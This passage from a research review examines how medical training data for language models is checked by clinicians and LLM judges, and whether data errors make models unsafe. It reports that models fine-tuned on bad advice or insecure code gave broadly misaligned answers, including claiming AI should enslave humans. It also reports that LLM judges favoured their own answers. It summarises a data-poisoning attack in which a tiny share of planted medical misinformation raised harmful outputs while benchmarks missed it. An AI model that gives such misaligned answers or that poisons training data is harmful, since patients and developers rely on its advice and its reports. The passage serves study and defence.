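Conflicts of interest are also hard to detect when reviewers don't know whose model they are training. A doctor who advises one health-software company might unknowingly grade a competitor's answers. The developer can ask reviewers about such ties before assigning work. It can also have someone outside the company choose the audit sample and publish the results, so that neither the reviewers' next contract nor publication depends on a favourable verdict.

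## Automated checkers as filters or substitutes

A language model can read an entire corpus that is too large for clinicians to finish. Developers can use this automated checker as a filter that selects items for clinicians to read and decide on. They can also use it as a substitute for clinicians' judgment, in which case a training item can be kept, removed or preferred to another without any clinician seeing it.

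### What each job requires

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 items contain a dangerous error, and two checkers read them all:

| | Dangerous, flagged | Dangerous, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 180 | 20 | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| Checker B | 100 | 100 | 98 | 9,702 |

Checker A is the better filter, even though it classifies only 80% of the items correctly and checker B classifies 98% correctly. At five minutes per item, clinicians would need 178 hours to read the items A flags and 833 hours to read the whole set. If they catch 70% of the errors they see, they would find 126 errors using A, only 14 fewer than by reading the whole set. With B, they would finish in 17 hours but find only 70 errors.

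A false alarm wastes five minutes of a clinician's time if the checker is a filter, but removes a good training example if it is a substitute. If A deleted everything it flagged, 92% of the deleted items would be sound. B would delete few sound items but leave 100 dangerous ones in the corpus. A filter therefore needs to miss few dangerous items, and a substitute must also raise few false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a checker suits either role, because one that passed every item would also be right 98% of the time.

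Some real checkers resemble A. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), an LLM judge rated 44% of 120 answers unsafe. A majority of three physicians rated only eight (6.7%) unsafe, all of which the judge had flagged. Using the judge as a filter would have saved the physicians from reviewing 67 answers, but using it as a substitute for them would have discarded about 45 acceptable ones. Eight unsafe answers are too few to show that the judge rarely misses one, since the 95% interval for the share it catches extends down to about 68%.

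The two judges in MeditronFO's audit each found only three of the six factual errors, and they were also more useful as filters than as substitutes for the clinician. Reading only the items Gemini flagged would have cut the clinician's reading from 60 items to 26, but would have missed one item the clinician rejected. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) likewise considers it more realistic for judges to pick out problem cases for clinicians than to work alone.

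### MedVAL

Checkers usually need training examples that experts have labelled. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, avoid this with a method called MedVAL. Its checkers mainly compare a text with its source, such as a summary with the radiology report behind it. To make the training data:

1. GPT-4o writes a faithful text from a source, unless an expert has already written one.
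2. GPT-4o writes a second version with errors of a randomly chosen severity, δ, which is 0 for no risk, 0.33 for low, 0.67 for moderate and 1 for high.
3. GPT-4o grades both versions on the same scale.
4. The software keeps the pair if the grades fit the planted severity.

If *a* is the grade of the faithful version and *b* the grade of the altered one, the test in the last step is

consistency = 1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6 ≥ 0.9

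Suppose the source prescribes 300 mg of gabapentin once daily for a patient with failing kidneys, and the altered summary changes this to three times daily, an error of severity 1. If GPT-4o grades the faithful version 0 and the altered one 0.67, the consistency is 0.96 and the procedure keeps the pair. If GPT-4o misses the error and grades both 0, the consistency is 0.67 and the procedure discards the pair. The new checker is therefore not trained to find serious errors that GPT-4o can insert but fails to detect.

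The team fine-tuned five models on the 57% of pairs that passed. It then tested them on 840 machine-written texts, including answers to questions about medicines and Spanish translations of hospital notes. Twelve physicians had graded these texts for risk. The average F1 for separating safe from unsafe texts rose from 66% to 83%. F1 combines precision (the share of a checker's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of true positives it finds):

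F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most of the rise came from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which went from 15% to 81%. The average for the other four models rose from 79% to 83%, and GPT-4o's score fell by about one percentage point.

For a filter, the share of unsafe texts caught matters more than F1. The paper reports this share as "sensitivity" and the share of safe texts passed as "specificity", but the two columns appear to be the wrong way round. The published accuracies add up only if the class behind "sensitivity" makes up about 56% of the texts, and that is the share the physicians graded safe. With the columns exchanged, the results are:

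| Model | Unsafe texts caught, before → after training | Safe texts passed, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% → 56% | 9% → 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% → 79% | 67% → 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% → 75% | 86% → 84% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 81% → 83% | 78% → 85% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 91% | 84% → 79% |

On this reading, the trained GPT-4o would do about as well as checker A on the 10,000 items, catching 181 dangerous ones and raising about 2,040 false alarms. The trained Qwen3-4B, which the team released, would miss a quarter of the dangerous items. F1 would measure how well a model recognises safe texts, and a checker that passed everything would score 71%. If the paper's labels are right, training lowered GPT-4o's catch rate from 84% to 79%. Developers can determine which reading is right from the graded texts, which the team has published as *MedVAL-Bench* (2026).

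The claim that GPT-4o matches a single expert is based on 90 texts that several physicians graded. Aali and colleagues took the majority grade as correct, then compared GPT-4o with one randomly chosen physician. They concluded that GPT-4o trailed the physician by at most five F1 points. The comparison was fair to the physicians, since each one's grade helped form the majority. But it covered only 15 texts per task, and in most tasks the checker could compare the text with a source.

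Checking a dose in a training answer often means noticing an error without a source text to compare it with. The clinical notes in *MEDEC* require the same skill, and on them the trained GPT-4o was right 63% of the time, up from 58% before training. Aali and colleagues present MedVAL as a way to prioritise texts for review, not as a replacement for physicians.

### AutoMOOVE and unanimous clinicians

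Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues built AutoMOOVE to compare models by automating the choice between two answers. An LLM judge reads a clinician's vignette with both answers and replies that the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. It judges each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the result counts as a tie if the verdict changes.

This precaution matters because judges often favour an answer because of its position. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 17% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The bias was much stronger in Muse-Glimmer-30B, one of AutoMOOVE's judges. When it compared the largest MeditronFO model with MedGemma, the MeditronFO model won 65% of the time if its answer came first and 18% if it came second.

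The team tested the judges on 576 pairs of answers from the MOOVE platform. At least two clinicians had reviewed each pair, and all the reviewers of a given pair had reached the same verdict. The best judge, Gemma-4-31B, matched the clinicians' verdict on 76.4% of the pairs (kappa 0.583). It disagreed with them on the other 136 or so, sometimes by calling a tie.

Choosing only unanimous pairs makes the judge's task easier, because it leaves out the 749 pairs that clinicians disagreed about, which probably included most of the close calls. Across all 1,325 pairs, the judge's kappa with the clinicians' majority was only 0.361. Some of the unanimous agreement must also have been due to chance, because 402 of the 576 unanimous pairs had only two reviewers.

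On the full set, an individual clinician matched the majority of the other reviewers with a kappa of 0.309, slightly below the judge's 0.361. For overall preference, a developer collecting only one opinion per pair would therefore lose little by using Gemma instead of a clinician. But almost none of the pairs included an answer from a MeditronFO model, so the test is weak evidence of how well the judge grades those models.

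### When clinicians agree poorly

The judge did much worse on safety. Its kappa with the clinicians was 0.311, which Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues describe as close to the 0.306 between clinicians. The two figures are not directly comparable, though. The first comes from 148 pairs, apparently those where the reviewers also agreed about safety, while the second includes their disagreements. The paper's appendix has a fairer comparison, between the judge and each individual review:

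| Criterion | Judge and clinicians, selected pairs | Judge and one clinician | Two clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical soundness | 0.606 | 0.478 | 0.509 |
| Safety | 0.311 | 0.204 | 0.306 |
| Fit with the setting | 0.597 | 0.486 | 0.615 |
| Appropriate confidence | 0.604 | 0.414 | 0.398 |
| Clarity and completeness | 0.574 | 0.418 | 0.446 |

On safety, the judge agreed with a clinician about a third less than another clinician did.

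Even a true match would not be good enough. Suppose that each clinician's verdict reflects the true difference in safety plus independent random error, and treat kappa as a correlation, which is roughly right here. If *r* is the correlation between one clinician and the truth, two clinicians will correlate at r × r. An agreement of 0.306 then implies

r = √0.306 ≈ 0.55

Low agreement between clinicians therefore limits even a perfect judge to an agreement of about 0.55 with individual clinicians. A judge as reliable as a single clinician would reach 0.306. Gemma reached 0.204, which is well below the limit for a perfect judge and implies a correlation with the truth of about 0.37.

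When doctors agree with each other at close to chance, a checker's agreement with them is almost no evidence that it detects harm. Hosseini and colleagues asked pairs of doctors which of two answers was more likely to cause harm. In the four batches of 100 questions, their agreement works out to kappas of 0.21, 0.11, 0.15 and −0.06. To find out whether a checker detects harm, developers should test it on planted errors or adjudicated items instead of individual clinicians' opinions.

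### Language models as expert annotators

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models could not directly replace experts. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini on 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. They gave the models the annotation guidelines and compared the models' labels with those the experts had agreed on.

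The study is only weak evidence about medical review. Its one biomedical task was to label parts of COVID-19 abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other, which involved no judgment about patients. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 84.5% right. The study did not measure how often a single expert would have matched the agreed labels, so it cannot show how far the models fell short of one.

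All six models are now old, and newer ones do very well on narrow tasks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to extract diagnoses from answers and to record whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. A clinician checked the results and found precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96 on every task. The answers to these tasks are in the text, so a developer could reasonably let such a model decide alone whether a gabapentin item states the patient's creatinine clearance.

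Newer models are less dependable when judging quality or safety. On AutoMOOVE's unanimous pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol had a kappa of 0.395, the lowest of the six judges tested and well below the much smaller Gemma-4-31B.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of models scored safety almost a point lower than clinicians did on average. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), by contrast, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians when assessing whether answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two models grade the same answers to HealthBench questions, and the scores were 59.9% and 69.3%. Developers therefore have to calibrate a judge against clinicians on each task, because a threshold that worked elsewhere may flag nearly everything or hardly anything.

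### Why copies of one model are not independent

Running a checker several times is cheap, and it would be very effective if each run missed errors independently. Suppose a single run catches 95% of the time an error that the model understands, but only 5% of the time one that it does not. If 70% of the errors are of the first kind, one run catches

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%

Five independent checkers with that catch rate would miss an error together only 0.3% of the time. Five runs of the same model do much worse:

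- A majority vote of the five runs catches 70%, because it corrects slips on the familiar errors and almost never catches the others.
- Flagging an item if any run objects catches 77%, but it also adds up the false alarms from all five runs.

Tseng and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They sampled five answers from the same model and took the majority. Compared with asking once, this raised average accuracy across the five datasets by 0.7 points for GPT-4o and 0.2 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither model improved on the COVID-19 abstracts.

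Different models offer more protection, but they are trained on much of the same text and can share mistakes. A majority vote of three AutoMOOVE judges had a kappa of 0.564, slightly below Gemma alone. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, even when four judges from different companies all agreed, the stricter clinician disagreed with them on about one item in four. Still, requiring all four judges to approve an answer, rather than two, roughly halved the number of answers wrongly accepted.

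Letting the models see each other's answers makes their agreement even less informative. Tseng and colleagues had three models compare labels and reasons for up to two rounds. Accuracy improved and agreement became almost perfect, but the group still mislabelled some items that one model had initially labelled correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its labels, whether right or wrong, while the other models sometimes changed correct ones.

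### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

A checker is least independent when it also wrote the data, as gpt-oss-120b did for MeditronFO's synthetic questions. It may catch random errors in its answers, but it will probably miss systematic ones because it is prone to the same errors when checking.

MeditronFO's data contains a hint of this problem. The team ran its eight-attempt filter with both gpt-oss-120b and a second model, Qwen3.8-27B. On exam questions with human labels, gpt-oss never reached the label for 8.4% of items, and Qwen never reached it for 5.6%. On the synthetic exam questions, where gpt-oss had written the labels, the figures were 7.7% and 7.2%. The gap shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 0.5, as would happen if gpt-oss were repeating some of its own mistakes. But Qwen still rejected slightly fewer of the synthetic items than gpt-oss did, so using Qwen as the checker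 instead would not have removed more of them.

Models can also favour their own style. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, GPT-5.5 came second for safety when it graded the answers itself and close to last when models from other companies did. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that this bias can distort comparisons between models even when a judge's overall agreement with people looks high. If a developer used GPT-5.5 to choose which of GPT-5.5's answers to train a new model on, the new model could pick up the same bias.

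The best protection is a check that doesn't rely on a model's memory. For the gabapentin item, a language model could extract the creatinine clearance and the recommended dose, which current models do well, and a program could then look up the limit in the drug label's table and flag any answer above it. The three-phase review of MedCalc-Bench combined automated checks with physicians' judgment.

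Clinicians also need to read some of the items that the filter passes, because any errors it missed are in that group. Suppose they read 300 random items from the 7,860 that checker A passed and find no dangerous errors. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the passed items, or about 79, could still be dangerous, even if the clinicians overlooked nothing. Planted errors give a more precise estimate of the filter's catch rate. A different model or a clinician should write them, because errors written by the checker itself may be the kind it detects most easily.

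## Whether faulty medical data makes models unsafe

The second premise of the case for review is that errors in the corpus would change the model's advice. Clinicians and automated checkers can find these errors, but removing them improves safety only if the premise holds. A model learns from many items, so enough correct ones can outweigh some wrong ones. Whether they do depends largely on how similar the errors are to one another.

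### Random and systematic errors

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real doctor's answer that shows both kinds of error. The answer comes from HealthCareMagic-100k, a collection of about 100,000 exchanges from a medical consultation website. A patient had pain and a swollen, tender neck 36 hours after partial root canal treatment, and asked whether to cancel a flight and a diving trip the next day. The doctor saw no need to postpone the trip and recommended an antibiotic called "Augmenting".

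*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language software, defines systematic errors as those that share a common cause and random errors as those with no single root cause. The misspelling of Augmentin is probably a random error that few other answers repeat. The reassurance is more worrying, because it would be a systematic error if doctors on the site regularly underestimated urgent symptoms.

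A little arithmetic explains why the difference matters. Suppose many training items ask for the same dose. The fine-tuning loss is lowest when the probability the model gives each answer equals that answer's share of the items. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and the errors fall evenly on *k* different wrong answers, then

P(right answer) = 1 − e

P(each wrong answer) = e / k

If wrong labels are spread evenly across k wrong answers, the right answer remains the most likely one as long as the share of wrong labels, e, is below k/(k + 1). That threshold is about 91% with ten different wrong doses and 50% with only one possible wrong answer.

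Random errors in training data cancel only partly. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the model may still give a wrong dose one time in five, because chatbots often choose among answers in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns them. If a corpus has only one item about a rare drug, no other items can offset an error in it.

Systematic errors do not cancel out. If every item about a patient with failing kidneys gives the standard gabapentin schedule, the model learns that schedule for such patients. Correct items about other patients may even reinforce the error.

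Experiments outside medicine have produced broadly similar results. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models learning arithmetic on long numbers still performed well when up to 80% of the training answers were random. Wrong answers a model had generated itself did more damage than random ones, even when the two datasets were equally accurate. This is a concern for synthetic medical data because one model may have written every answer.

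*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three small or older models on several tasks, including classifying reviews as positive or negative. On that task, flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Flipping 40% lowered the weakest result from 94% to 58%, not much better than a coin toss. Typing errors in the reviews made almost no difference.

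A developer may not notice that a model is learning a wrong rule. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems and applied a fixed wrong rule to the answers for some of them. The training loss fell, as it does when training goes well, but the model's accuracy on those problems fell too.

Omissions seem to pass easily from training data to model. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examined a model trained on a language model's labels to mark names in text. The labelling model had also missed about 79% of the names that the trained model missed. Some of those names may have been hard for both models, but a medical model could similarly learn to leave out a warning that its training answers never include.

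Outdated guidance is a common source of systematic error in medicine because many documents repeat the same outdated recommendations. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found that all eight language models tested had memorised outdated medical knowledge, and traced some of it to their training data.

Giving a model the current guideline when it answers doesn't fully solve this. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models both the old and the new version of 1,709 recommendations. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, kept outdated content in 10.7% of its answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, and in 3.0% when the recommendation was new. Since the prompts included the old recommendations,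 the outdated content may have come from the prompts rather than from training.

### Misinformation planted in training text

In the best-known experiment on false medical training data, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety service, summarizes the study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

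The planted text made up 0.001% of the data, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. In a corpus of 10 billion words, that would be 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them increased by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would not have detected the problem.

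A tiny share of wrong items can affect a model because those items may make up much of what the corpus contains on one subject. If MeditronFO had only 60 items about gabapentin for patients with failing kidneys and 50 of them were wrong, the wrong items would be 83% of the items on that subject but less than 0.01% of the whole corpus.

Alber and colleagues also proposed a screen that checks a model's answers against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things such as drugs and diseases. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. It checks only the answers, so the false text stays in the corpus. It could also miss errors that depend on the patient. Gabapentin treats nerve pain after shingles, so an answer recommending too high a dose for a patient with kidney disease might pass unless the graph included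 doses by kidney function.

The experiment shows that a corpus can be almost entirely accurate and still produce a more harmful model. It is weaker evidence of how much harm ordinary mistakes do, because an attacker can choose the subject and repeat the same falsehood. But websites also repeat false claims, and developers rarely check them. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon who worked on the study, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

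### Bad medical advice and misbehaviour outside medicine

False training data can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% when they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

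Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can also make it give misaligned answers to questions outside medicine. Betley and colleagues cite a related study in which models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports gave misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases. One of the medical examples was advice to a parent to give vinegar to a child who had swallowed bleach. A later paper, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), reports that a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time to 168 prompts outside medicine.

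In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment. Fine-tuning on the correct answers did not make it misaligned.

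The team then mixed subtly wrong answers with correct ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. Ten of the test's 44 questions were about health, so the score of the model trained on health advice reflects its answers about health as well as how far the effect spread beyond medicine.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns, and found one that was most active on text by morally dubious characters. This pattern became more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test.

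Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures that included health advice, and found noticeable misalignment only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. But their paper is inconsistent about smaller amounts. The results section calls the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data insignificant, while the conclusion describes a dramatic drop in performance and safety at 10%. The 25% figure from OpenAI is better supported, but it comes from one model and one way of writing wrong answers.

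Good data can reverse the effect quickly. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on about 120 correct examples. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice. The researchers did not report the same test on the model trained on bad health advice.

The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. By analogy, a small amount of good general data might stop a medical model from behaving maliciously without correcting the wrong doses it had learned.

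### Why honest mistakes may behave differently

These experiments used large amounts of deliberately wrong data. The MeditronFO audit suggested that 3% to 16% of an earlier version's synthetic items contained an unsafe recommendation, which is below the 25% share of wrong data at which OpenAI's model misbehaved. The unsafe recommendations were also mistakes, whereas OpenAI's researchers had asked for wrong answers.

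The apparent intention behind the errors seems to matter. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for insecure code, for example to use in teaching. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flaws in the code alone cannot explain the misbehaviour. The researchers suggest that the model learns from what the assistant in the examples seems to intend.

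Research on the internal workings of models supports this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that training on misaligned data strengthens patterns related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. They searched a million web documents for the origin of the patterns that caused misbehaviour and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A medical text in which a doctor forgets to adjust a dose doesn't resemble these stories, so training on it may not strengthen the same patterns.

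Wang and colleagues also trained models on mistakes people had made naturally, including wrong maths solutions and vulnerable code from public projects. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but those models also produced a lot of garbled text. After the researchers excluded the incoherent models, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Correct human data caused nearly as much misbehaviour as faulty data, and neither strongly activated the pattern linked to dubious characters.

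None of this human data was medical, and training on any text in an unfamiliar style may have worsened GPT-4o's behavior. Still, this is the closest available test of whether honest mistakes make a model malicious, and it appears that they don't. But a model can be dangerous without being malicious. For example, a chatbot could recommend an overdose to everyone with kidney disease and still give a harmless answer when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

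### Accidental faults in doctors' answers

Shi and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on naturally occurring faults in medical data. They had GPT-5.6 Sol score every answer in HealthCareMagic-100k for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Only 27.68% scored 1 or 2, the scores they count as relatively safe. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote 45,000 answers to be safer, and five clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites in three rounds.

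The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on different mixtures of the safer data and 50,000 unscreened answers. The safer data consisted mostly of rewritten answers, though it may have included some harmful originals that the team's selection method failed to remove. The number of training steps was the same each time. The table gives the share of safe answers to 466 patient questions, as judged by GPT-4, and the HealthBench score, both in percent:

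| Share of training from safer data | Llama: safe answers | Llama: HealthBench | Qwen: safe answers | Qwen: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 19.9 | 69.7 | 33.5 |
| 25% | 42.7 | 20.5 | 71.9 | 33.9 |
| 50% | 55.6 | 21.3 | 78.5 | 34.2 |
| 75% | 64.2 | 20.1 | 82.6 | 33.2 |
| 100% | 74.7 | 19.8 | 86.3 | 33.0 |

Safety improved steadily as the share of safer data rose, by 36.7 points for Llama and 16.5 for Qwen. Scores on HealthBench, a general test, hardly changed, so as in the poisoning experiment, they did not reflect a large difference in safety.

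The gains are probably too large to be noise. In a separate comparison, Llama gave 57.3% safe answers after training on a set of 25,000 examples and 62.9% after training on a random 80% of them. Both sets should have had about the same proportion of harmful answers, so a difference of five or six points between runs may mean little, but noise is much less likely to explain a difference of 37 points.

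The result does not isolate the harm done by factual errors, because the rewriting also made answers more cautious, removed definite diagnoses and added advice to see a doctor. The safety criteria penalise an AI system for prescribing a specific drug or a personal dose, even if the dose is right. A doctor's good prescription could therefore score as unsafe, so the 27.68% does not mean that nearly three-quarters of the answers were medically wrong. The judge used much the same criteria as the rewriting, which favours models trained on the rewritten answers.

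To check GPT-4's judgments, clinicians assessed 480 answers from the models in that separate comparison. Their verdicts matched GPT-4's 88.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. This agreement makes it more likely that the trained models differed in safety as the team defined it. But to isolate the effect of factual errors, the researchers would have needed a version of the data in which only the facts had changed. The corrected labels of MedCalc-Bench come closer to such a test.

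The experiment does show that a model picks up habits that recur across its training answers. Overconfidence in doctors' replies is a systematic fault even if no reply contains a false statement, and a reviewer who checked only facts would not correct it.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe for reasons other than errors in the data. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The medical version did worse on every safety measure, and its score on one measure of failure rose from 0.211 to 0.294. This was only one pair of models, but it means a developer cannot blame data errors just because a model became less safe after medical training. The proper comparison is with a model trained for just as long on better data, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

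### What auditors should look for

Auditors should give priority to errors that recur. These include outdated treatments and missing warnings, as well as the wrong doses and missed emergencies that targeted searches look for. Such errors reach users. In *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), experts collected 96 wrong answers from models. Of these, 17 had errors in dosage or choice of medicine, 13 gave outdated guidance, and 13 gave other incorrect treatment advice. These errors were found in answers, so they suggest what to look for in training data but don't prove that the errors began there.

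Typing errors in questions deserve much less of a clinician's time. An isolated wrong answer about a common subject is also less urgent than one about a rare drug, because the corpus may have no correct item about that drug to outweigh it.

A low overall error rate is reassuring about random errors, but not about systematic ones. A corpus of 500,000 items, with 500 on each of 1,000 topics, contains 5,000 wrong items if its error rate is 1%. If those errors are scattered across the topics, each topic has about five wrong items and 495 right ones, and a model trained on the corpus would probably give the right answer on most topics. If the errors instead make up every item on ten topics, the model would have nothing correct to learn from on those ten.

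A clinician who read 300 random items would find about three errors in either corpus. To tell the two apart, she could read ten more items on the topic of each error. In the first corpus, nearly all of those 30 items would be correct, and in the second, all 30 would be wrong. At five minutes per item, the extra reading would take two and a half hours.

This follow-up works only for topics that appear in the sample. Three errors can reveal at most three of the ten faulty topics, so targeted searches are still needed. An audit report should give error rates by topic and list which errors shared a cause, because two corpora with the same overall error rate can produce models that differ greatly in safety.

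## Whether expert review makes models safer

Better data can make a medical model's answers safer. Shi and colleagues showed this with doctors' answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten, and clinicians reviewed more than half of the rewrites. But GPT-5.6 Sol made the changes, so the experiment didn't measure how much the clinicians contributed. That would require comparing models trained on the same data before and after clinicians reviewed it.

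### The ideal experiment

Suppose a developer has 50,000 answers about medicines. Clinicians review one copy of the set, correcting the gabapentin dose for patients with failing kidneys and adding missing warnings. The developer leaves a second copy unchanged, then trains the same base model on each copy with the same settings and number of steps. Both models answer the same new questions, and clinicians who took no part in the review rate the answers for harm without knowing which model wrote them.

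Chance differences between training runs can be mistaken for an effect of the review. Two runs of Apertus-70B on the same corpus differed by 0.65 points, so the developer should train several models on each copy of the corpus.

Reviewed answers may also differ from the originals in ways that have little to do with clinical judgment. Clinicians might delete a tenth of the answers and make the rest longer, and either change could affect the model. A third copy of the data, corrected by a language model instead of clinicians, would help test this. If a model trained on that copy gave advice as safe as that of the model trained on the clinicians' copy, the gain would have come from corrections that didn't need a clinician.

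The number of test questions depends on the size of the effect. If a share *p₁* of answers contain a severe error without review and *p₂* with it, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

questions per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430 questions per model, and a fall from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200. If a clinician takes five minutes to rate each answer and earns $150 an hour, rating both models' answers would cost about $11,000 in the first case and $80,000 in the second. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number needed. A large developer could easily afford this, and so could some universities, but none of the studies in this section did all of it.

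### From exam marks to patients

The result also depends on what the researchers measure. Exam accuracy is the easiest outcome to measure, because a program can check the letter the model chose, but it is also the furthest removed from patient care. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, one model's answers became much safer while its score on HealthBench, a far broader test than an exam, hardly changed.

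Ratings of harm measure safety more directly, because a rater can treat advice to take too much gabapentin as worse than an untidy explanation. But they are still judgments about what might happen if someone followed the advice. Researchers can also observe what doctors or patients do with the answers, and whether the patients get better or worse. Patient outcomes matter most, but they take the longest to measure and depend on many things besides the training data.

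NOHARM, a test of advice to doctors, is a detailed current measure of potential harm. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) built it from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, altering the details to protect patients' privacy. They chose 100 cases from ten specialties and made ten variants of each, changing details that should not affect the advice.

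For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in total. Three physicians separately rated every action from 1 to 9:

- An action rated 7 to 9 is one the model should recommend, and leaving it out is an error of omission.
- An action rated 1 to 3 is one the model should not recommend, and including it is an error of commission.
- Ratings of 4 to 6 mean that the benefit is uncertain.

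Ratings at either end of the scale mark the most serious errors. For the woman with shingles pain, physicians might rate the standard gabapentin schedule a 1 and adjusting the dose to her kidney function a 9. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

Among 24 current systems, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Every system did better than recommending nothing, which would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. The lowest rates came from products that search medical references before they answer. These products also differ from general chatbots in other ways, but their results suggest that developers may be able to prevent many severe errors without changing the training data.

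More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Deleting false statements from the training data would do little about a model that fails to order a blood test or to tell a patient when to seek urgent care. Clinicians would have to notice what the training answers leave out and add it, which takes longer than rejecting a bad answer.

Language models grade the answers in NOHARM. Their agreement with physicians on whether an answer included an action (kappa 0.80) was about the same as the agreement between physicians (0.78). But the grader often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it, which can overstate harm. Requiring all three physicians to agree has the opposite effect, because it downgrades some errors that two of them considered severe. Wu and colleagues therefore advise against reading the percentages as rates of harm to real patients.

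NOHARM is also too small to detect modest improvements. A model tends to make the same mistakes on all the variants of a case, and the correlation between results within a case is 0.5 to 0.85. The number of independent cases that would give the same precision is

1,100 / (1 + 10 × correlation)

This comes to between 116 and 183, which is enough to separate the best systems from the worst, but probably not enough for a developer to detect that its review had lowered severe errors from 10% to 8%.

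A safer model does not guarantee safer care either. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write management plans for these cases, with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the model had made. Some benefits of better training data would be lost in the same way.

### Corrected labels in MedCalc-Bench

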